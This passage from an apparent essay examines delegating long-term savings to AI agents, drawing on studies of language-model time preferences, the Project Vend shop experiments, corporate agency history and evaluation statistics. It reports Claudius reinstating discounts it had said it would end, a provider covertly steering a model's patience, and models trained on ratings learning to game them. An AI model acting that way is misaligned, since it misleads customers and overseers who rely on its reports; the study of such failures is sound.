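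A more basic requirement is that a longer wait should require a larger reward. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. Most of the models did not show the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clear exception. With Qwen3-4B the pattern was reversed, so longer delays required less compensation, even though reasoning made models more consistent in most of the study's other tests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, however, found no switching point for Qwen3-8B on 19 of 27 questions, so whether a model looks coherent depends partly on how researchers ask. Tak and colleagues tested only openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters, and their result may not hold for the strongest commercial ones.

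A provider can also change a model's patience by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded this activity in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 300 pairs of long-term and immediate choices and calculated the average difference between the two. They then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activity while it ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Subtracting the difference made short-term answers more likely, and larger multiples made the text worse. The team calls this evidence suggestive, since it comes from 20 test prompts and one small model.

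If the method works on larger models, a provider could match an agent to its customer's plan. But a provider that charges a percentage of the balance could also use it to make the agent slower to pay out, and a customer or regulator could not detect this by reading the agent's instructions.

### What a patient answer implies

A person who waits for the $85 goes without something they could have bought today. A language model has no expenses and nothing to enjoy, so its patient answers do not show that it can resist temptation. They may reflect the many texts in its training data that recommend saving.

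A savings agent needs to keep applying the principal's plan every month, even when the principal asks it not to, but it doesn't need to resist temptation of its own. In January, the employee can say that saving is the better choice. The questionnaires show that many models can say this too, but not whether they would act on it in February.

The most patient agent is not always the best. For example, a model with a discount rate (k) near zero would be a poor choice for an 80-year-old with no children unless it adjusted to that person.

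### Agents that run a shop

Tests in which an agent runs a business come closer to the employee's problem, because the agent makes many decisions and has to remember the earlier ones. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, founders of the start-up Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine and tries to increase its net worth. Some runs went very well, but no model did well consistently, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model tested, had runs that failed badly. In a typical failure, the agent misread its situation, for example by assuming that an order had already arrived, and then went off on a tangent or abandoned the business. Full memory was apparently not the cause, since the models generally stalled well after their memory had filled up.

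Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, then worked with Andon Labs on Project Vend, an experiment with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For a month in 2025, an agent named Claudius, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed the shop. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. AI Central's *AI Runs the Store* reports that employees talked it into discounts and that it sold expensive items below cost. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

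After an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius announced that it would end the discount codes, but several days later it was offering them again. Present bias probably did not cause this lapse, although it looks like the employee's broken plan, because Claudius gained nothing from a customer's discount. More likely, Claudius gave the latest request more weight than a decision it had made days earlier. If so, a penalty for lapses would not help much, and it would be better to put the rule in ordinary software that the agent cannot override, such as a payment system that rejects any sale below cost or any withdrawal outside the plan.

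The second phase of Project Vend supports this. Claudius received newer models, software for tracking customers and stock, and a procedure that made it check costs before quoting a price. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop became profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent. Anthropic wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. Because the models and the tools changed together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

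Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that the manager cut discounts by 80% and halved the number of free items, but tripled refunds. It approved lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused. A savings plan that required a third party's consent for early withdrawals would be weak if that third party were an AI as lenient as this one.

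Journalists at The Wall Street Journal pushed such an agent further, talking it into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A savings agent would face a harder version of this pressure. A shop agent can refuse a customer because it works for the owner, but a savings agent is supposed to obey its principal, the same person who asks it for money on payday.

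Andon Labs has since given agents longer commitments. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent with $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so without sales the $100,000 would cover only about 13 months' rent. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A café in Stockholm started better, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), published about two weeks after an agent took over there. Neither result is strong evidence about patience. New shops often lose money at first, which a patient owner may accept, and the café's two good weeks could come from curious visitors.

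Newer simulations make waiting part of the task. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), language models run six competing and cooperating firms (two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers) over several months. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent manages 20 vending machines and pays for every restocking visit, so it must weigh a certain cost now against later sales. E-Commerce Bench delays the payments an agent receives. These simulations can test whether an agent invests sensibly for a later return. But they reward business profit, and nobody in them plans to spend the money or wants to spend it early.

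### Waiting for an AI

An agent's patience would matter less if using the agent made people less patient. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in online experiments, reported in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* and described by Petrova (2026) in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient*. In one experiment, participants imagined booking a holiday and asked either a human travel specialist or a chatbot for advice. Everyone waited 20 seconds for a reply. Before they saw their travel options, they chose between a rebate of $30 now and $35 in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot were more likely to take the $30 and reported that four weeks felt further away.

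Li and colleagues explain this by the association between AI and speed. Thinking about something fast, they argue, speeds up a person's sense of time, so any delay feels longer. They tested the explanation in several ways:

- When they told participants that the AI took extra time in order to give better advice, the effect disappeared.
- When participants asked for investment advice, the AI made them more impatient if it replied after 15 seconds, but not if it replied at once.
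- When a later rebate on a phone was due in "one month", the AI made people less willing to wait for it. When it was due on "October 17", it made no difference.

Two further experiments show that "impatient" does not quite describe how people behave when dealing with an AI. Participants chose between a food assistance programme with larger weekly payments for nine weeks and one with smaller payments for fifteen. Those dealing with an AI leaned towards fifteen weeks, because the extra weeks of benefits seemed longer. With car loans, they preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments, because the years of debt seemed longer too. Paying off a loan sooner usually saves interest, so this preference probably left people better off. If using an AI makes time feel longer, people may take a rebate too early but also clear their debts faster, so they could end up richer or poorer overall.

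The team looked for the same pattern in real car loans from the third quarter of 2022. They compared loans across the industry with those arranged through LendingTree, an online service whose algorithm selects loan offers, and adjusted for differences in credit scores. LendingTree's customers chose shorter loans. Li and colleagues concede that this does not prove the algorithm was the cause. People who compare loans online may care more about price or want to be out of debt sooner for other reasons, and they may not think of a list of loan offers as advice from an AI.

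The experiments are better evidence, but for a narrow claim. Participants mostly imagined their purchases, and the researchers varied who gave the advice but not what it recommended. The experiments do not show what happens when an AI urges people to save, or whether the effect lasts beyond a single choice. The effect may also fade if people stop associating AI with speed as they get used to agents that work on a task for hours.

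### Two kinds of patience

The $30 rebate shows how a user can become less patient while using a patient AI. On the questionnaire's formula, anyone with a k below about 0.006 should wait for the $35. At a model's k of 0.0016, the $35 is worth $33.50 today, so the model would recommend waiting. A user with a k of 0.0055 values the $35 at $30.33 and would also wait without the AI. If using the AI makes four weeks feel like five, that value falls to $29.35 and the user takes the $30 despite the model's advice.

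If an AI agent only gives advice, the user's own patience still determines whether the money is saved or spent. An agent that controls the money can apply its own patience, but only until the user overrides or dismisses it. The longer the wait feels to the user, the more reason they have to do so, so the agent may need a stronger obstacle to early withdrawal than the user would have needed alone. A provider that advertises its model's patient answers to questions has therefore not shown that its customers will save more.

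The experiments also suggest some simple precautions. An agent could reply immediately or explain why it needs time. This matters for schemes like Schrage's, in which the agent holds back its work on purpose. The agent could also say when each delay will end. An employee who has to give a month's notice before a withdrawal may find the wait easier to accept if the agent says the money will arrive on 12 March.

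## Corporate history: retained earnings and managers

Tests of AI agents have lasted months at most, but companies have kept and invested other people's money for generations. A company has no natural lifespan, and its directors decide how much profit to pay out as dividends and how much to keep. Shareholders hold the residual claim but cannot withdraw the cash themselves, so they depend on the directors much as the employee depends on an agent that controls a savings account.

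### Dodge v. Ford

John and Horace Dodge subscribed for $10,000 of shares in the Ford Motor Company when it began in 1903. By July 1916, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the company had sold 1.27 million cars at a profit of $174 million. It paid a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year, and between 1911 and 1915 it also paid $41 million in special dividends. It still had a surplus of $112 million, and held about $54 million in cash and bonds.

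In 1916 Henry Ford, who was president and owned 58% of the shares, decided to stop the special dividends indefinitely. The regular dividend alone came to 2% of that year's $60 million profit. Ford wanted to double the size of the main factory, build blast furnaces on the River Rouge near Detroit, and cut the price of the car from $440 to $360. He said his ambition was to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued.

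The trial court ordered the company to pay out $19.3 million, which was half of its cash ($26.3 million) minus the $7 million in special dividends it had paid since the brothers sued. The court also banned the blast furnaces and capped the company's total assets. In February 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend and lifted both restrictions. The planned expansion would cost about $24 million, so the company could have paid for it all at once and still had nearly $30 million, with more cash coming in every day. The judges declined to rule on whether the expansion was wise, because they were "not business experts".

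Law students know Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. for its statement that a corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, which Rhee (2023) calls gratuitous. The court ordered the dividend even assuming that Ford's expansion was in the shareholders' best interest, because the company had far more cash than the expansion needed.

The court's order covered only money the company had already earned. Ford could still influence future profits, because the court left prices and wages to the directors. At 600,000 cars a year, the $80 price cut alone saved buyers $48 million a year, two and a half times the court's dividend. A rule that makes an agent pay out a share of the profit offers little protection if the agent can shrink the profit, as the provider of a savings agent could by charging the fund more.

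Ford was an unusual manager because he received about $11 million of the dividend himself and no other shareholder could outvote him. He also had business reasons to keep the money in the company. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for the River Rouge factory. The Dodge brothers had been selling their own cars since 1914, so every dividend also helped a competitor.

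Later in 1919 Ford bought out the other shareholders, and the Dodge brothers received $25 million. Their $10,000 investment had grown by more than 60% a year, excluding dividends. They were right that the company held too much cash in 1916, but they would probably have been much poorer if it had paid out all its profits from the start.

### Jensen's argument

Most managers of large companies own only a small share of them, so they gain little from a dividend. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) explains why they may resist paying one. Payouts leave managers with less money to control and make it more likely that they will have to ask investors for more, who will then examine their plans. Growth gives managers more power, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a growing firm has more senior jobs to offer its staff. Managers therefore have reasons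 to expand a company beyond the size that is best for its owners, which economists call empire-building.

The problem is worst in firms with a lot of free cash flow, which Jensen defined as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, judged by the return shareholders could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Suppose shareholders could earn 8% a year elsewhere and the company earns 5% on the profits it keeps. After ten years, a dollar has become $1.63 inside the company, but it would have become $2.16 outside. A patient manager who keeps the money therefore makes shareholders worse off. A dollar the company will hold for ten years is worth about 75 cents to them today, and one it will hold for 31 years is worth about 42 cents.

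A manager can promise future payouts by raising the dividend, but can cut it later. Jensen thought debt made a firmer promise. If a company borrows money and hands it to shareholders, it must pay interest, and the lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it stops. Jensen cites evidence that share prices rose 21.9% in two days when companies replaced ordinary shares with debt, and fell 9.9% when they did the reverse. Debt used this way is a commitment device for managers, and the lenders have a strong reason to enforce it, unlike a provider that would rather keep a good customer than hold them to a penalty.

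Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, and oil companies had more cash than good places to drill. They kept exploring, although in one set of estimates the value of what they gained ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought retailers, mining companies and an office equipment maker, mostly with poor results. Takeover threats then forced Phillips and Unocal to borrow, buy back shares and cut their spending, and Arco did so voluntarily. Shareholders of the three companies gained 20% to 35% of market value.

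Jensen did not recommend heavy debt for every company. A fast-growing firm with many good projects has no free cash flow to waste, and debt makes bankruptcy more likely. He studied leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, and very few had ended in bankruptcy. He added that a thorough test would need time and another recession. One came in 1990, and many buyouts from the late 1980s defaulted.

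The argument still applies to much of the economy. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a 2025 assessment of Jensen's influence, reports that most of the value and earnings of public companies comes from those mature enough to pay out cash. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

### What managers did with spare cash

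It is hard to tell whether managers waste money, because firms with a lot of cash often have good projects too. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for companies that had received money without a new reason to invest it. From 110 companies that had won or lost large lawsuits, mostly in the early 1980s, they kept 11 winners whose cases concerned past events or products that no longer mattered much to the business. The median award, after taxes and legal fees, equalled 22% of the firm's assets. The median firm's market value was about half the book value of its assets, which suggests that it had few good uses for more money. Managers who served their shareholders would have paid most of the award to shareholders or lenders.

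| What the firms did | Amount for the median firm, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Raised dividends | 0% |
| Invested more in their existing business | 6% |
| Bought other businesses | 101% |
| Bought back more of their own shares than before | 15% |
| Paid their top three executives more | 16% |
| Borrowed more for the long term | 15% |

The figures are separate medians, so they do not add up to 100%. DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business, and within two years it had sold two of its three new businesses. Most firms that bought back shares bought them from large outside shareholders, who might have challenged the managers. Blanchard and colleagues estimated that after three years the median firm was worth $31 million less than if it had instead put all the money it invested into an account earning 10%. A different assumption about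 the firm's value reduced the estimated loss to almost nothing.

Three of the firms made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other companies within three years, which Blanchard and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the threat of a takeover can itself cause waste, because a firm that holds cash attracts bidders, who may waste the money themselves, and a manager who wants to stay independent does better to spend it first.

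Eleven firms, most of them struggling, cannot show how common such behavior is. Some of the spending was also useful. Several firms used the money to close failing businesses, paying for redundancies and the cleanup of old sites. Jamesbury built a new plant, and its market value rose by more than the award when the news came out.

Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, studied a larger sample of 487 acquisitions between 1977 and 1993. Cash-rich firms were more likely than others to attempt acquisitions and to buy companies in unrelated industries. When they bid, their market value fell by seven cents for every dollar of cash they held beyond their needs. The combined companies' operating performance also fell abnormally afterwards.

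If shareholders expect managers to waste cash, a dollar inside a badly governed company should be worth less than a dollar. In *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007) estimated that $1 of cash in a poorly governed American firm was worth between $0.42 and $0.88, and that good governance roughly doubled that value. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 1,958 firms between 1990 and 2003, they first estimated how much cash each firm needed for its business and counted the rest as excess. They then compared the best-governed third of firms with the worst-governed third. One comparison counted firms as well governed if they had few defenses against takeover, and another if they had large institutional shareholders who could watch the managers.

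The top of that range seems too high. Doubling $0.88 gives about $1.76 for each dollar that a well-governed firm holds, which is possible only if the firm has excellent projects and finds it very expensive to raise money for them. That seems unlikely for a typical public company. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell, in *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings*, also found lower valuations and profits among firms that combined excess cash with weak shareholder rights, but little evidence that excess cash changed the overall link between governance and profitability.

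Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith found that badly governed firms spent their excess cash faster than well-governed ones, on assets that earned low returns. Managers at these firms kept the money from shareholders and then spent it on their own priorities, so the problem was not that they were too patient. An AI agent that only wanted a large balance would hold on to the money instead, and its principal would not get it either.

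The law can also affect payouts. In *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2000) compared 4,000 companies in 33 countries and found that payouts were higher where shareholders had stronger legal rights. This supported the explanation that companies pay dividends because minority shareholders can force them to. If companies paid dividends to build a reputation for fairness before issuing more shares, payouts should have been higher where shareholders had weaker rights and needed more reassurance.

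La Porta and colleagues also found that, in countries with strong shareholder protection, fast-growing companies paid out less than slow-growing ones. Shareholders with strong rights seem willing to wait when a company has good uses for the money, whereas those with weak rights take whatever they can get. The right to demand a payout may therefore make people more willing to delegate and wait. But the countries differ in more than their laws. In *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends* (2008), Fidrmuc and Jacob studied 6,982 firms in 41 countries and found that cultural traits, such as individualism, explained payouts better than the origins of a country's legal system did.

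### When keeping the money was right

Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett ran for decades, has paid one small dividend since he took control in 1965. From then until 2024, its shares gained 19.9% a year on average, compared with 10.4% for the S&P 500 with dividends included. Buffett told shareholders in 1984 that a company should keep a dollar of profit only if it can reasonably expect that dollar to add at least a dollar to its market value. An early rule forcing Berkshire to pay out its profits would have cost its shareholders a great deal, but Berkshire is famous because it did so well, so its record doesn't show what usually happens when companies keep their profits.

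Wayne Mikkelson and Megan Partch (2003) studied American companies that held more than a quarter of their assets in cash for at least five years. These companies performed at least as well as similar firms and tended to grow faster and spend more on research. Large reserves therefore do not always lead to waste, particularly at firms with something to invest in.

More recent studies also question Harford's result on acquisitions. Gao and Mohamed (2018), in *Cash-rich acquirers do not always make bad acquisitions*, found that cash-rich buyers did better on average than cash-poor ones. The pattern came mostly from deals in the 1990s and 2000s and from buyers who would have struggled to raise money elsewhere. They conclude that firms with a lot of cash often hold it because their managers know of good deals. Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, also found no evidence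 that cash leads firms into harmful acquisitions. Harford's data end in 1993, and Lie and Liu note that companies have since faced closer scrutiny of their cash and stricter rules on corporate boards. If governance improved for those reasons, the later results are consistent with Jensen's argument that managers waste cash when nobody monitors them.

Managers can also be less patient than their shareholders. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) describes a manager who cares about today's share price. Suppose the manager can raise this year's profit by $1 by cutting maintenance or research, which lowers next year's profit by $1.20. This trade loses money if a dollar next year is worth nearly as much as one today. Investors are not fooled, because they know managers do this and subtract $1 from every firm's reported profit when they value it. But a manager who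 refuses to do it makes the firm look $1 worse than it is, so all the managers give up $1.20 to gain $1. An AI agent could face the same pressure if its customer or provider judged it by each month's balance.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan offer a third view of managers in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers of companies incorporated there harder. Because companies often had factories in other states, the researchers could compare factories in the same state owned by protected and unprotected companies. Managers who gained protection paid their workers more, especially office staff. They closed fewer old factories and also opened fewer new ones, whereas empire-builders would have opened more. Productivity and profits fell. The managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid difficult decisions.

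A savings agent could fail in a similar way by leaving money in an old, expensive investment because its instructions don't include moving it. No low balance or missed payment would reveal the problem.

### Pressure on Japanese companies

Japanese companies have long held large amounts of cash. In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies on its two main markets to compare their returns with their cost of capital and publish plans to improve. About half of the companies on the Prime Market, the section for the largest firms, then had a market value below the book value of their net assets. In January 2024 the exchange began publishing a list of the companies that had responded.

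The exchange did not order anyone to pay dividends, and it warned companies against relying on one-off payouts, but Japanese companies announced a record amount of share buybacks in 2024. The timing suggests that public comparison can move managers who had ignored their shareholders for years. It does not prove this, because inflation had returned, making idle cash more costly to hold, and activist investors were also pressing companies. Higher buybacks are not necessarily a sign of success either, since some of these firms may have had good investments to make.

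A regulator could similarly require providers of savings agents to publish what their customers' money had earned after fees, what a cheap index fund would have earned, and why the agent still held any large balance in cash. Charles Schwab's internal analyses contained such a comparison, but its clients did not see it.

### Which controls carry over to AI agents

Companies have several ways to discipline managers, and some suit a savings agent better than others.

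| Control | How it works on managers | How it could work on a savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | Cash leaves the managers' control, but directors can cut the payment | A payout rule can bind the agent, but the money may reach the principal at a tempting moment |
| Debt | Lenders can start bankruptcy proceedings if payments stop | The provider can owe the principal fixed payments |
| Votes | Shareholders can elect new directors | The principal has the only vote, and may use it on payday |
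| Takeover | A bidder can buy the company and replace its managers | A rival provider can offer to manage the fund, if the principal can move it |
| Dismissal | The board can replace a manager | The principal can replace the agent, subject to any notice period |

The manager's closest counterpart is usually the provider. A provider that charges a percentage of the balance earns more as the fund grows, just as the managers in Jensen's argument earned more as sales grew. It can also lose income or reputation, so the threat of dismissal or a rival's takeover bid gives it a reason to behave well. These threats may not work on the AI system itself, because it has nothing to lose.

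But an AI system could still accumulate money unnecessarily if training had left it with a goal of making the fund large. Controls that work through the provider's profits would then help only if the provider could detect and correct that goal. Payouts work regardless of the agent's motive, because an agent cannot hoard or misuse money it no longer holds. Jensen argued that managers likewise lose power when they pay out cash. Payouts are therefore the corporate control that carries over best to an AI system whose goals are uncertain.

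Debt can constrain the provider but not the AI system, which cannot go bankrupt. If a provider promised a customer $500 a month from the age of 65, the customer could sue for a missed payment, and the provider's other creditors would take notice. The promise would be worthless if the provider had no assets, so a regulator would need to check that it could pay, as regulators do with insurers.

Savings agents would be easier to take over than companies, since a rival would only need to win over one customer at a time. But in the study of lawsuit windfalls, managers who feared a bid made their firms less attractive by spending the cash on things a buyer would not want. A provider that expected to lose a customer could likewise put that customer's fund into investments that are slow or costly to sell. Rules would have to limit such investments or require the provider to pay for moving them.

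A public company also has a share price, which savings agents lack. Shareholders who need money can sell some of their shares, so a patient and an impatient person can both own the same company without arguing over its dividend. The Dodge brothers complained that they could not do this, because nobody would pay a fair price for shares in a company whose president refused to pay out its profits. A saver cannot sell a locked fund either, because the lock would not protect the savings if the saver could sell on payday. The price also reflects what investors think of a company's managers. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith could estimate that a dollar held by a poorly governed company could be worth 42 cents only because investors trade shares every day. Nobody trades claims on an employee's savings fund, so no price would fall if its agent began to waste the money.

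A company can pay a large dividend without worrying about what shareholders will do with it. If a savings agent did the same for someone with present bias, the payout would discipline the agent but undermine the savings plan, because the person would be tempted to spend the money. Small, regular payments do less harm than large, irregular ones like Ford's special dividends. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman argued in 1984 that some shareholders like dividends because "spend the dividends but never sell the shares" is an easy rule to keep.

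One way around this is to take the money away from the agent without giving it to the principal. For example, the employee could decide in advance that the whole fund will move to a different provider every five years unless they renew the current one. The old provider would have to hand everything over, which would reveal any shortfall, but the money would stay locked under the original plan. When deciding whether to renew, the employee would judge whether the provider's results justify trusting it with the money again, as Jensen wanted investors to do when managers came back for more. A provider could not keep the fund merely because the employee had put off a decision. Each move would cost something, and a provider could still take money out before the transfer by charging heavily in the fifth year, much as Ford could reduce the company's profit before anyone divided it. The contract would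 therefore have to fix the fees for all five years at the start.

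## Measurement: evaluating and correcting long delegations

An employee who decides every five years whether to renew a provider has to judge whether the agent invested well or was lucky, and five years is usually far too short to tell.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Let α be the agent's true advantage, meaning the return it earns each year above a cheap fund of similar risk. Luck pushes each year's result above or below α by a typical amount σ, the standard deviation. When the employee averages T years of results, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the typical error in the average falls to σ/√T. The advantage stands out once it is z times as large as this error. Setting α = zσ/√T gives

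T = (zσ/α)².

Statisticians often set z at 2, which gives an agent without skill about a 2% chance of passing. If α is 1% a year and σ is 5%, T is (2 × 5/1)², or 100 years. If α is 2%, T is 25 years. After T years, a skilled agent still has only a 50% chance of passing, because bad luck may lower its results. An agent with a 1% advantage needs about 200 years to have an 80% chance.

Checking the account every month or every day does not shorten the wait. If each year is split into n periods, the advantage per period is α/n and the standard deviation of luck per period is σ/√n. After T years the employee has nT results, so the standard error of their average is (σ/√n)/√(nT) = σ/(n√T). Dividing the advantage per period by this error gives α√T/σ, which does not depend on n. The average compound return depends only on the first balance, the last balance and the time between them, so the balances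 in between do not improve the estimate of it. They do help to estimate σ, so the employee can learn fairly quickly how risky an agent is, but not whether it has an advantage.

The table shows how often a skilled agent would still trail the cheap fund when σ is 5%.

| Length of record | True advantage of 1% a year | True advantage of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 42% | 34% |
| 5 years | 33% | 19% |
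| 25 years | 16% | 2% |
| 100 years | 2% | almost never |

Hidden costs are just as hard to find in the returns. It would take 400 years to detect a charge of 0.5% a year, so Schwab's clients could hardly have discovered from their statements what its cash holdings cost them. Pooling results across customers helps only to a limited extent, because an agent probably makes similar bets for all of them. If half the variance in results is common to every account, pooling a million accounts shortens the time needed from 100 years to only 50.

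An agent's effect on saving is much easier to measure than its skill at investing, because one customer's spending habits have little to do with another's. The same kind of formula applies, with the number of customers in place of the number of years. Suppose saving rates vary between people by about 10 points of income and the agent raises them by 0.6 points. Comparing about 2,200 customers who have the agent with 2,200 who don't would give a standard error of about 0.3 points, half the size of the effect. A provider could run that test in a year but would need to follow customers for longer, because most of the first-year gain that Choi and colleagues measured for automatic enrolment later disappeared.

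### What principals judge instead

Principals don't wait a century to judge an agent, so they rely on whatever record they have. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal (2008) studied about 3,400 pension funds and similar institutions between 1994 and 2003. These institutions hired investment managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin but then stopped beating it. Where the researchers could compare a dismissed manager with the replacement, the institution would have done about as well by keeping the old one. These were professional buyers advised by consultants, and an employee with a phone app would probably do no better.

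Frequent reviews can make matters worse by selecting mostly for agents whose risks rarely show up in a single year's results. Suppose the employee dismisses any agent that trails the cheap fund in a calendar year. An agent with a true advantage of 1% passes five such reviews about 7% of the time, and one with no skill passes about 3% of the time. An agent that beats the fund by 1 point in nineteen years out of twenty and trails it by 30 points in the other passes all five reviews 77% of the time, even though it costs the employee about half a point a year on average.

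The agent, or its provider, may also change its behavior to suit the review. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* describes a manager whose talent nobody knows, including the manager. Each year's result is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and the manager's next salary depends on what employers infer about the talent. The manager therefore works hardest early on, before employers have settled on an opinion. This motive, which economists call career concerns, can also distort investment, because the manager picks projects for their effect on reputation instead of their return to the firm.

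Career concerns would be weak if principals read noisy results correctly. If skill varies between providers by about 1 point a year and the average provider has none, a careful employee should attribute only a sixth of a five-year lead to skill. But principals who chase recent winners, as the institutions in Goyal and Wahal's study did, reward short-term results far more than that. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. Around 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if that somewhat reduced the company's value. An employee who reviews a patient agent's balance every year gives its provider the same kind of target, and may end up with a one-year horizon instead of the thirty-year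 one they were paying for.

The pressure on an AI agent can begin in training, before anyone hires it. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. A developer cannot wait thirty years to find out whether a savings decision was right, so it would have to reward an earlier measure, such as a simulated balance or a customer's rating. The model might then become good at producing high ratings.

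### How the principal becomes a worse judge

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the economics and law of agency to AI. Principals traditionally control agents by designing incentives, monitoring their actions and enforcing the rules afterwards. Kolt argues that each method may fail with AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent has reached. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it must check with the user, whether it may pass work to other agents, and how the user would find out that something had gone wrong.

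Long delegation can weaken the principal's ability to check an agent, even one slow enough for anyone to follow, such as a savings agent that makes one transfer a month.

One reason is that the principal never learns the task. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students were given a chatbot for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on personal finance. By analogy, an employee whose agent has invested for them since age 25 may reach 55 without ever having compared two funds.

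People can also lose a skill they once had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced specialists and the change took only months.

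People can also approve requests out of habit. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often sensible, but someone who dismisses nine pointless warnings is likely to dismiss the tenth without reading it. A savings agent that asks for approval every week would similarly train its principal to approve without reading. An override log like the one Schrage proposes would reveal the habit only after it had formed.

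The last difficulty is that leaving becomes more expensive as the fund grows. There is little direct evidence of this for AI agents, but simple arithmetic supports it. At 5% a year, gains make up about 39% of an untouched investment after ten years and 77% after thirty. If selling triggers a 15% tax on the gains, switching to other investments costs about 6% of the balance after ten years and 12% after thirty. The true cost is often lower, because the employee might have owed some of that tax eventually and many pensions are exempt. Stocker and Lehr (2025) describe a less tangible problem in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, arguing that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts and depends on it, and the more harm it could do if it stopped serving them.

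These problems reinforce each other late in the delegation, when the most money is at stake. An untouched fund growing at 5% a year gains about half its final value in the last fourteen years, when the principal has gone longest without practice. The principal can legally revoke the agent's authority at any time, but that right helps little if they can't tell that something is wrong.

### What evaluators can measure in AI agents

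The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run a model six times on each task, fit a curve relating success to human working time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

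The measure becomes unreliable at the long end because METR has few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warned in May that it could not measure longer horizons reliably. METR (2026) noted in March that no task took over 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often shifts a result by a factor of two in either direction. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66.

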